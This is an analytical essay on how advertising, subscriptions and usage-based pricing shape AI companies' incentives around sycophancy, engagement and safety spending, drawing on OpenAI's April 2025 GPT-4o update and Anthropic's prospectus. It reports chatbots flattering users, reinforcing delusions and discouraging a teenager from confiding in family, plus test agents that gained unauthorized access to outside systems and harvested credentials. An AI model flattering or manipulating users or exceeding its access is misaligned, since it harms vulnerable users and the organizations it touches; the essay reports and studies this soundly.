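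The model fits a shared feed like Sora's much better than a private chatbot conversation. In the model, a social network moderates because other users see the offensive posts. When someone asks a chatbot for help with a cyberattack, other users never see the answer, so refusing doesn't help the company keep those users. The model is therefore weak evidence that AI companies funded by advertising will have leaky safety filters. It does suggest that a company's investment in better filters depends partly on whether it can earn anything from them, so inadequate technology may be only part of the explanation for lax moderation.

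### Rivals, catastrophes and users who can't judge

None of these models includes two companies that respond to each other. Ji and colleagues consider a version in which the company gives up part of its advantage to users, as if under competitive pressure, and most of their results still hold. But that version has no rival that could win customers with a cheaper ad-free plan, which would make it harder to raise the price for premium users. Zhang and colleagues let users leave for an outside alternative and conclude that a better alternative leads to fewer ads, partly because they assume that competition increases the long-run advantage of ad-free answers. The alternative never changes its ads or prices in response. Liu and colleagues study a single platform.

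The models also leave out catastrophic harm. In them, a company loses money when its users leave or will pay less, but someone injured by a chatbot-assisted attack may never have used the chatbot. Their measures of social welfare count only the benefits to users and, in the work of Ji and colleagues, the company's profit. A policy that is best by these measures could be disastrous for everyone else. Adding expected legal costs would help, but only up to the amount the company could pay. If a disaster would cost $100 billion and the company would go bankrupt after paying $10 billion, it has a financial reason to count only a tenth of the harm.

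In the models, users also know what they are getting. Ji and colleagues' users can tell how much each plan's ads worsen the answers, and Liu and colleagues' users know the moderation policy. Yet in the book-buying experiment by Salvi and colleagues, most people failed to notice which books a persuasive chatbot was promoting. If users in the worked illustration didn't notice the 20% loss of quality, ads would bring in revenue without reducing what users were willing to pay. The company would then profit most by showing everyone a full load of ads, including the user who now pays $75 to avoid them. Ji and colleagues also assume that the company can commit to the amount of advertising it announces, but they note that users may find this hard to check when sponsorship affects the answers themselves.

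## Engagement incentives in products without advertising

Anthropic objects to advertising partly because it rewards engagement, or how long and how often people use a product. Without ads, Anthropic wrote, "Claude's only incentive is to give a helpful answer." But a company funded by subscriptions also needs people to keep using its product. ChatGPT's best-known episode of flattery happened in April 2025, more than nine months before OpenAI put ads in the product.

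### Light, heavy and free users

An extra hour of use lowers this month's profit on a flat subscription, but it may also make the subscriber less likely to cancel. If a share *d* of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays for 1/*d* months, so:

expected profit from a subscriber = (monthly fee − monthly inference cost) / *d*

More use therefore pays only if it cuts *d* by a larger percentage than it cuts the monthly margin. The table shows this for a $20 plan on which an hour of use costs 50 cents. All the figures are invented.

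| Subscriber | Monthly margin | Cancel each month | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light, 4 hours a month | $18 | 15% | $120 |
| The same person at 8 hours | $16 | 8% | $200 |
| Heavy, 30 hours a month | $5 | 2% | $250 |
| The same person at 34 hours | $3 | 1.9% | $158 |

Four more hours of use by the light user are worth $80 to the company, because a habit makes cancelling much less likely, but the same increase by the heavy user loses the company $92, because that person was unlikely to cancel anyway.

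A free user who sees no ads costs the company money for every hour of use, and the company recovers it only if the user subscribes. If a new subscriber is worth $200 and four extra hours of use a month cost $2, those hours pay off only if they raise the user's chance of subscribing that month by at least one percentage point. That is a large increase, given how few ChatGPT users pay.

Investors can reverse the result for free users. In late 2025, they valued OpenAI at $500 billion while ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, or $625 per user. They were also paying for research and business products, so each additional user added much less than $625 to the valuation. But even a tenth of that, $62.50, would cover more than two years of light free use. This gives the company a reason to keep free users active, though not to keep them talking for hours.

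The most profitable subscriber likes the product but seldom uses it. Flattery is a cheap way to make people like a chatbot, since a flattering answer takes no more computing than a candid one. It may raise costs if some people respond by talking for hours, but a company can limit that by capping use.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it much more sycophantic. The model praised bad ideas, validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

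OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of how an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. OpenAI refines its models partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer, among other qualities. For this update, OpenAI added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down often points to a real mistake, but people also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes that the new signal, combined with other changes that had each looked beneficial, weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse.

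OpenAI's tests before the release looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small group of users and comparing their ratings and usage with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company weighed their impressions against the test results and launched the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

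Users began complaining at once. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It then promised to treat personality and behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process, planned trials with volunteers before some launches, and said it would announce even small updates.

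*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that by April 2025 the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure at the company. OpenAI had tested several candidates for the update. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of one called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH was too eager to keep conversations going, but OpenAI released it anyway.

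The withdrawal also did less than it seemed to, because OpenAI went back to a version from late March that Altman himself counted among the "too sycophant-y" ones. Hill and Valentino-DeVries explain that OpenAI didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. The March version remained the default until August.

OpenAI presents the episode as a technical mistake, and its quick reversal supports that. The flattery was so obvious that it annoyed customers and embarrassed the company, which was bad for business. But a financial incentive can help cause a technical mistake. OpenAI trained the model on what users liked, chose among versions partly by how often people came back, and overruled the staff who objected. None of these steps depended on advertising. OpenAI also had less excuse for lacking a sycophancy test, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

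### Return visits after GPT-4o

In response to the reporting, OpenAI said it aims for "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company tracks return visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. Return visits are some evidence of usefulness, because people do stop using a tool that doesn't help. But people also return to a chatbot because it flatters them, and a count of daily visits can't separate the two reasons.

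OpenAI accepted some commercial cost to reduce the problem. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford University and the watchdog group Common Sense Media found it better at detecting mental health problems. OpenAI then estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These figures don't show that ChatGPT caused either condition.

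Some users complained that the new model was cold and that they had lost a friend. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal to increase daily users by 5% before the end of the year. That month, OpenAI also said it would relax some restrictions, and it began letting people choose a friendlier personality.

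The memo shows that OpenAI still felt pressure to gain daily users after what it learned in April. It is evidence about the company's goals, not about how it trained later models, and a company can gain daily users by making its product more useful. The memo also shows a gap in OpenAI's later promise not to optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, because a company can keep that promise and still train its models to bring people back every day.

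### Why people return to a flattering model

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others endorsed users' actions about 50% more than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of these posts.

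The researchers then measured how this affects people. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI's verdict that they were right or wrong. In another, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The table compares the group that had the sycophantic AI with the other group.

| Average rating by participants | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
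|---|---|---|
| How right they had been | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the AI's answers | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

People therefore preferred the model that gave them worse advice, at least where the forum's judgement was right. They also didn't seem to recognize the flattery, since they called the sycophantic model objective or fair about as often as the other one. That may explain why OpenAI's testers liked an update that its most vocal users soon hated. Subtler flattery may make customers more loyal, even though they can punish a company for flattery they notice.

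The experiments have two weaknesses. In the real-conflict experiment, the researchers instructed the less flattering model to treat the user's actions as unjustified, so they compared agreement with criticism. A balanced model might have done better. The researchers also measured whether people said they would return, which is weaker evidence than whether they actually returned.

A later experiment dealt with the first weakness. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people each talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic AI 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

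Meta's paper *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators picked the more engaging of two answers, and Meta trained a model to predict their choices. Other models predicted whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. Meta used all these predictions to select training examples for the next version of the chatbot.

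After the public launch in July 2024, Meta compared eight new versions with their predecessors in week-long tests on randomly chosen users. Seven increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how often people used the chatbots and 19.4% in how much active users used them. For a fixed group of users, the first figure means 8.8% more people active on an average day, well above the 5% that OpenAI's memo asked for, though in a different product. The amount of use fell by 2.9% with the remaining version because Meta had relied too heavily on its predictions.

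Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so its reasons for doing this may not apply elsewhere, but the method would work just as well for a company that sells subscriptions. Nie and colleagues measured engagement, safety violations and how well the chatbots stayed in character, but not whether the people who talked more were better off.

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and recruited 981 people to use it daily for a month, randomly assigning them to conditions such as text or voice. The assignment had no significant effect, but people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, according to the summary in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026). Heavy use may cause loneliness, but lonely people may also use a chatbot more.

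Some people also benefit from a validating chatbot. Users quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) credited ChatGPT's support with improving their mental health. Others lost confidence in their own work when they realized the praise had meant nothing. A company can't serve both groups well by following average ratings alone.

### Companions and the plan for adult content

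Companion apps sell emotional attachment directly. Replika, which lets people create an AI friend, used OpenAI's models in 2020. Its former head of AI told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that many users fell in love with their companions. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal feelings. Customers who feel this way are unlikely to cancel, so subscriptions can reward a company for fostering emotional dependence even if it shows no ads.

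OpenAI's staff argued over whether to keep supplying its models to Replika. Some thought it was too risky for vulnerable people, while others thought that adults should decide for themselves. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, said that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

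Other companies took up the business. Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. After families sued it over harm to teenagers, it stopped offering open-ended conversations to under-18s in November 2025. xAI added animated companions to Grok in July 2025, at first for paying subscribers. A company that charges a flat fee has an incentive to offer companions as long as the attachment they create brings in more revenue than the computing for long conversations costs.

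OpenAI nearly returned to this market. In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. The company planned to launch this "adult mode" in the first quarter of 2026, but in late March it put the plan on hold indefinitely and said it needed to focus on other products, according to Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*. In September 2026, ChatGPT still refused erotic requests and the plan had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

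Focus is a plausible reason, because OpenAI was closing Sora at the same time, but there was also opposition to adult mode. Thubron writes that some executives opposed it, including Ryan Beiermeister, then vice president of product policy. OpenAI later fired her over what it said was a sex discrimination case, an allegation she denies. Investors were also worried after Grok produced undressed images of real people, some of them minors, which led to bans in some places and threats of legal action against xAI. Even investors who want growth may therefore oppose a product that could add users, if they think the scandal would cost more than the growth is worth.

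### Lawsuits over harm to users

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI for wrongful death. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died.

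In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about sycophantic and delusional answers and cited at least six deaths, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. Their letter named Anthropic as well as OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Character.AI and Replika, so the attorneys general weren't treating advertising as the cause of the problem.

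Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. Its Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, also names Altman as a defendant. On 14 October, eight more states sued, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that people would trust it, and that this led it to reinforce delusions and encourage self-harm. They want changes to the product, financial penalties and the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

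OpenAI points to the protections it has added, including age prediction, parental controls and, since August 2026, a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* notes that many of the states' claims may concern events before that version appeared. Common Sense Media found that some of OpenAI's protections didn't work as intended and urged the company to restrict ChatGPT to adults until they did.

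The lawsuits could help settle whether the sycophancy was accidental. PPC Land, reporting on the Florida case, calls it "a designed feature" of GPT-4o, while OpenAI says it was an unintended result of training. Internal records would be better evidence than either account. In June, a coalition of 42 attorneys general demanded documents on OpenAI's advertising, its engagement and retention strategies, and its models' sycophancy, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition*. The suits also change companies' incentives. If keeping an extra million users attached brings in $100 million and the expected legal cost is $150 million, a company that cares only about profit will make its product less engaging.

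### How much comes from advertising

Most of the harm documented so far probably comes from selling to consumers, with or without ads. People like agreement, and companies train and select models partly on what people like. OpenAI's sycophantic update, Replika's dependent users and most of the early lawsuits all came before ChatGPT carried ads. Plans to sell ads later can't explain why a company would want its paying subscribers to become attached, and subscribers who see no ads received the same update. OpenAI may still have been building an audience of free users to sell to advertisers later, and investors may well have valued those users for that reason.

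Advertising changes a company's incentives most for heavy users. Under a flat subscription, the company saves on computing when they take a break. ChatGPT now suggests breaks during long sessions, which is good for OpenAI's finances as well as its users' health. If ads earn more than the computing costs, the company loses money on every break. That would be bad because heavy users had the worst outcomes in the study by OpenAI and MIT. Ads also give the company a reason to want more use from free users who will never subscribe.

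A flat subscription protects heavy users less than this suggests, because companies usually tune one default model for everyone. Most ChatGPT users are free or light users, and OpenAI benefits when they return. If flattery brings them back, the company has reason to build it into the default model, which also serves people who talk to it for six hours a day.

Anthropic faces a version of this pressure even without ads. In its share prospectus, it calls individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" because people who like Claude at home ask for it at work, as The New Republic reported. A loyal consumer may therefore be worth far more to Anthropic than a monthly fee. Anthropic also warns investors that the effects of regular use on mental health and social behaviour are "not yet fully understood". Refusing ads removes one reason for the company to encourage heavy use, but it still benefits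 when users return to Claude out of attachment.

The measures a company uses to train and select its models may matter more than its source of revenue. A company that trains on thumbs-up ratings and picks the version with the most return visits will tend to get a flattering model whether or not it sells ads. OpenAI has addressed this directly by promising to block launches over sycophancy, even when users like the model. Keeping that promise will sometimes require rejecting the version that would have brought in the most users.

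## Whether business customers pay for safety

A business has less use for a flattering model than a consumer does, because it pays for the model's mistakes. If a shop's chatbot promises refunds that the shop doesn't offer, the shop may have to pay them. If an agent sends a client list to the wrong address, the firm that used the agent has to answer to its clients. Anthropic's bet that safer technology makes more money depends largely on customers like these. The argument has four steps:

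1. Businesses bear the cost when a model makes mistakes or leaks data.
2. They will therefore pay more for a model they can rely on.
3. The research that makes models reliable also makes them safe.
4. Safety research therefore earns money.

Businesses bear much of this harm, but not all of it. A company whose coding agent deletes a database has to restore it. If the same company uses a model to write misleading advertisements, the harm falls mostly on the people who believe them, and the company considers that harm only to the extent that it expects to lose lawsuits or customers over it. The argument is therefore much stronger for damage to the buyer than for damage to anyone else.

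### What a reliable model is worth

When two models do the same job, the most a business will pay extra per task for the more reliable one is:

extra price = (error rate of the cheaper model − error rate of the reliable model) × cost of an error

Suppose, with invented figures, that the cheaper model costs 25 cents per task and gets 2% of tasks wrong, while the more reliable one costs 50 cents and gets 1% wrong. If an error costs the business $40, the reliable model prevents an average of 40 cents in losses per task and is worth the extra 25. If an error costs $10, the reliable model prevents only 10 cents in losses, and the business buys the cheaper one. The total cost is the same for both models when an error costs $25.

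Real price differences can be about this large. The Chinese company Moonshot sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro model at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The article's figures from Vercel, a platform for software developers, fit the formula. Open models, which anyone can download and run, processed more than half of the text on Vercel in August 2026, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Developers seem to send routine work to cheap models and pay much more for work where mistakes are expensive. But some may be paying for ability rather than reliability, because a cheap model may be unable to do the hardest tasks at all.

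The formula also assumes that the buyer knows the error rates. A software company can test the code a model writes, but leaks are too rare for it to judge a supplier by. Suppose one supplier has a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious leak each year and another has a one-in-500 chance. After ten years, a customer of either has most likely seen no leak and can't tell which supplier was more careful. The customer has to rely on audits, contract terms and reputation, which a supplier can sometimes improve without making its product safer.

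### Anthropic's finances

Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and presents itself as the careful choice, so its results may help show whether business customers pay for safety. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, reports revenue of $16.29 billion for the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, and an operating loss of $693 million. Financial Express reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the twelve months to September, up from just over 950 a year before. About 250 of them brought in at least $10 million.

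The prospectus also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, nearly five times revenue, but most of this was an accounting charge. Muppidi and Hirsch explain in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that Anthropic had raised billions of dollars from backers such as Amazon and Google through convertible notes, which are debt that later turns into shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and can exchange the debt for shares that are now worth $1 billion. If the company's valuation triples, the shares are worth $3 billion, so the company must record a $3 billion debt and a $2 billion loss, although it has paid out nothing.

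Changes of this kind made up $72.4 billion of Anthropic's loss. The operating loss added $0.7 billion, and other items outside its daily business made up the remaining $7.7 billion or so. The $72.4 billion charge reflects a real cost to earlier shareholders, who own less of the company once the notes become shares. But it has no bearing on whether Anthropic sells Claude at a profit. The operating result is a better guide to that.

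An amended filing on 2 November added third-quarter figures. The revenue figures below come from Sacra, and the first-quarter loss is calculated from the half-year loss and the second-quarter profit.

| 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | As a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $4.73 billion | −$1.67 billion | −35% |
| April–June | $11.56 billion | +$0.97 billion | +8% |
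| July–September | $16.96 billion | −$0.57 billion | −3% |

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes Anthropic's return to a loss to the $5 billion it spent on short-term computing. This bought extra capacity, so the loss is not a sign that safety work had become too expensive. A company with a costly approach to safety can evidently come close to covering its operating costs by selling to businesses. But Anthropic also has one of the best coding tools on the market, and we can't tell from these figures which customers came for safety and which came for code.

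Anthropic still can't ignore sales. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that its November share sale and a private placement together raised more than $107 billion. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace. Anthropic can pay that amount from savings, but it has to keep growing to pay the rest.

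Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that rivals without similar safety precautions might improve their models faster, Yeni Safak reports. Safety research could still raise what customers will pay for today's model even if it delays the next one, so whether Anthropic gains overall depends on which effect is larger.

However, the warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic expects. Nearly a third of the 335-page filing covers risks, and Jay Ritter, a professor at the University of Florida, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list many. A long list helps protect a company if investors later claim it misled them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely for his newsletter thezvi, thought Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible and was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices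 for safety. If he is right, investors may expect Anthropic to give up less for safety than it would.

### What businesses choose on

Anthropic's rise among business customers appears to support the argument. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) put its share of business use at 32%, ahead of OpenAI at 25% and Google at 20%. OpenAI had held 50% in 2023. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time in April 2026, according to data from Ramp, a business credit card provider.

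These figures show what businesses bought but not why. The Tech Portal mentions customers in industries with strict compliance rules, who might well care about safety. But it mainly credits Claude's strength in coding, where Anthropic's share was 42%. It doesn't cite a source for its figures.

A better test is whether customers switch to a rival when its model improves but the two companies' safety reputations stay roughly the same. If businesses choose mainly on safety, few should switch. The third quarter of 2026 came close to meeting these conditions. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% ($5.4 billion) that quarter, compared with 144% ($6.8 billion) the quarter before.

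Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI and others in that quarter, mainly because of the quality of its models. He says users disliked three successive versions of Claude Opus, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He also mentions problems with the data-retention terms for Claude Fable, another of Anthropic's most capable models, and claims by others that businesses use less AI in the summer. OpenAI's account to investors is consistent with this. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, OpenAI said that its growth had sped up after Astra's launch and that lower prices for its cheaper models had increased their use.

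All of this suggests that businesses care more about ability and price than about differences in safety. Many may still have minimum safety requirements, such as acceptable contract terms and no recent disaster, and then choose the best or cheapest model from the suppliers that meet them. An AI company would then earn a lot by meeting the requirements but almost nothing more by exceeding them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic presumably all meet the requirements of most businesses, which would then choose between them on ability and price.

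More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Safak. No model can build up much of a record of reliability in that time, which is further evidence against the idea that businesses pay for one. Customers may trust Anthropic to have tested its new models well, but they may just want the most capable model.

Futurum Group, whose analysts advise business buyers, names reliability, security and business value as the main obstacles to adoption in *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*. This is an analyst assessment, not a survey, and it covers only what slows adoption. It is therefore equally consistent with businesses paying more for safety and with their only requiring a minimum standard. Cost is also a common complaint. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that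 some organizations have already cut back because of AI usage costs, and Matt Rogers, the head of the company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential".

The complaint about Fable's data-retention terms shows that businesses act on at least one safety concern, the confidentiality of their own data. But confidentiality can conflict with other kinds of safety. A supplier that stores conversations can investigate suspected misuse, such as an attempt to plan a cyberattack. The stored conversations could also leak, so a careful bank may prefer a supplier that keeps nothing, which makes it harder for the supplier to catch dangerous customers.

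### Protecting the customer and protecting everyone else

Some reliability research also makes models safer. For example, teaching an AI agent to ignore instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or email protects the customer whose files the agent can read. It also protects outsiders, because an attacker could use a hijacked agent to attack someone else.

Research on agents that exceed their instructions has a similar double benefit. The prospectus describes tests in which four Anthropic models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real computer systems because an outside contractor's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. The Indian Express reports that one early model obtained administrator access, collected passwords or similar credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information. A business whose agent did this to another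 company could expect a lawsuit, so it has good reason to pay for an agent that stays within its limits. The same research might help prevent much worse failures by more powerful models.

Other safety measures do little for the customer. A drug company gains little from a filter that blocks questions about making biological weapons, because its employees aren't trying to make them. If the filter also blocks one legitimate question in 500, it delays the company's work while the benefit goes to the public, so the company would rather buy the same model without the filter. Protecting a model from theft also does little for customers, but the developer has its own reason to pay for it, because a thief could sell the stolen model or use it to catch up.

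Reliability can even make a model more dangerous. A model that completes long tasks without mistakes is more useful to a hospital, but also to a criminal unless it can recognize and refuse the criminal's request. Businesses pay for the ability to complete tasks but have much less reason to pay for such refusals.

Business customers therefore pay for product safety, which covers errors, leaks and hijacked agents, but they don't pay to prevent a catastrophe, or at least not anything close to what prevention is worth. Suppose, with invented figures, that extra precautions by one AI company would reduce the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in 10,000, which makes them worth $100 million a year to the world. A customer that would suffer a millionth of the damage gains $100 a year. It gets the same benefit if the company's other customers pay for the precautions, so it has no reason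 to pay even the $100.

Economists call something like this a public good, and governments usually pay for public goods through taxes or require them by law. An AI company has some financial reason to pay voluntarily, because a catastrophe could ruin it. Muppidi and Hirsch note that the prospectus lists legal liability and damage to the company's reputation among the consequences of the "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" that AI models could pose. But the company can't lose more than it owns, even if the harm to everyone else is greater.

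If customers don't pay for these precautions, the company's owners have to, by accepting lower profits. Anthropic's legal form, a public benefit corporation, allows this. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The law lets them decide how much weight to give each. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic tells investors it can't promise to achieve this purpose.

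Revenue from reliable products can make the underlying problem worse, because it also pays for more capable models. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that its growing use of AI in research could make capabilities advance faster than its safety work, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while acknowledging this danger. A business customer who pays for a dependable coding agent helps fund both capabilities and safety research, but has no say in how the company divides the money.

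### How charging by use rewards autonomy

In 2025, Anthropic received about $3.8 billion from customers who pay by use and $789 million from subscriptions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). The company therefore earns more when agents do more work, which happens when people interrupt them less.

Suppose a business customer's agent works for ten minutes, then waits twenty minutes for an employee to approve its next action. If the customer lets it continue without approval, it works all the time instead of a third of the time, and Anthropic sells three times as many tokens. The customer gets its work done sooner and saves the employee's time. Both companies gain from removing the approval step, even though it might have caught a dangerous mistake.

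But longer tasks also make reliability more valuable. If an agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of making a serious mistake at each step, the chance of at least one in a 1,000-step task is about 63%. Few businesses would leave that agent unattended. If the chance per step is one in 10,000, the chance over the whole task falls to about 10%, and some businesses would accept that. Anthropic can sell long unattended tasks only if its agents rarely go wrong, so charging by use gives it a strong reason to invest in product safety. This is probably the best argument that safety earns money. It applies to mistakes that the customer notices and is harmed by, and much less to misuse by the customer.

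Charging by use can also reward waste. If an agent takes 50 steps to do a job that needs 30, the seller earns two-thirds more for the same result. Businesses that watch their bills limit this, and Forrester expected Anthropic to respond in the near term by making its coding tool cheaper to run rather than more capable. The seller would still have little reason to cut waste that customers don't notice.

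Under this way of charging, the cost of refusing a request depends on whether the company has chips to spare. Suppose an answer sells for $1 and takes 40 cents of computing. If the company can avoid the 40 cents by refusing, it loses 60 cents. But Anthropic has to pay for much of its capacity whether or not it uses it. If a refusal leaves the chips idle, Anthropic loses the whole dollar. If another customer is waiting to use them, it loses almost nothing. Strict rules therefore cost more when there is a surplus of computing than when there is a shortage. If Anthropic's sales grow more slowly than the capacity it has promised to buy, it will have a stronger financial reason to relax its rules.

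In its prospectus, Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. Strict rules might therefore have cost it between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion of its $33.2 billion in revenue for that period, which is more than its operating loss of about $1.3 billion. The cost of enforcing the safety rules alone is lower, because some of these customers broke commercial terms instead.

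The Indian Express reports that Anthropic keeps earning money from such customers while it investigates, before it restricts or blocks them. It has good reason to investigate first, since a wrong accusation could shut down an innocent business, but a slow investigation brings in more revenue than a quick one. Anthropic expects the share to fall as it improves enforcement. If the share does fall and Anthropic reports the figures, outsiders will see it give up revenue to enforce its rules, which is stronger evidence than a statement that it takes safety seriously.

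### The leverage of large customers

A customer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars can ask for changes that a small one can't. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for 36% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and 21% in the third, but their spending rose from about $1.7 billion to about $3.6 billion, an average of roughly $700 million each in the third quarter. Forrester advises businesses to resist long-term contracts so they can leave more easily.

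Large customers can use this leverage to make a product safer or less safe. A bank might insist on better protection against hijacked agents, and Anthropic might give everyone the same protection. A software company might ask for fewer refusals or fewer approval steps. Since each customer mainly wants protection from its own losses, pressure from customers should improve product safety more than it reduces catastrophic risk. As the largest customers' share of revenue falls, Anthropic can more easily refuse any one of them, though a loss of $700 million a quarter would still be serious.

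The cloud companies have a different kind of leverage. Sales through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Reuters calculates that the cloud companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar of these sales in 2025. They also supply Anthropic's computing, can see its prices and terms, and develop models of their own. If Anthropic restricts a model, customers can often avoid the restriction by buying a rival's model through the same cloud account, and the cloud company earns money from either sale.

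### Consumers as a route to employers

Anthropic's consumer business is small compared with its business sales, but it helps bring in business customers, which is why the prospectus calls individual users a "top-of-funnel engine". Use spreads from one enthusiast to a team and then to the whole organization. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* points out that Dropbox, Slack and Zoom described their free versions similarly when they went public.

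The free version of Claude seems to be a cheap way to find business customers. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* reports that Anthropic expected a 2025 gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying for servers, of 50% counting only paying users and 47% including free users. Serving free users would therefore cost about 3% of revenue. Since each dollar of sales would leave about 50 cents, the free version would pay for itself if it led to 6% of revenue. These forecasts predate the end of the year, and the cost may have changed since, but 6% is a low target for a company that gains so many customers by recommendation.

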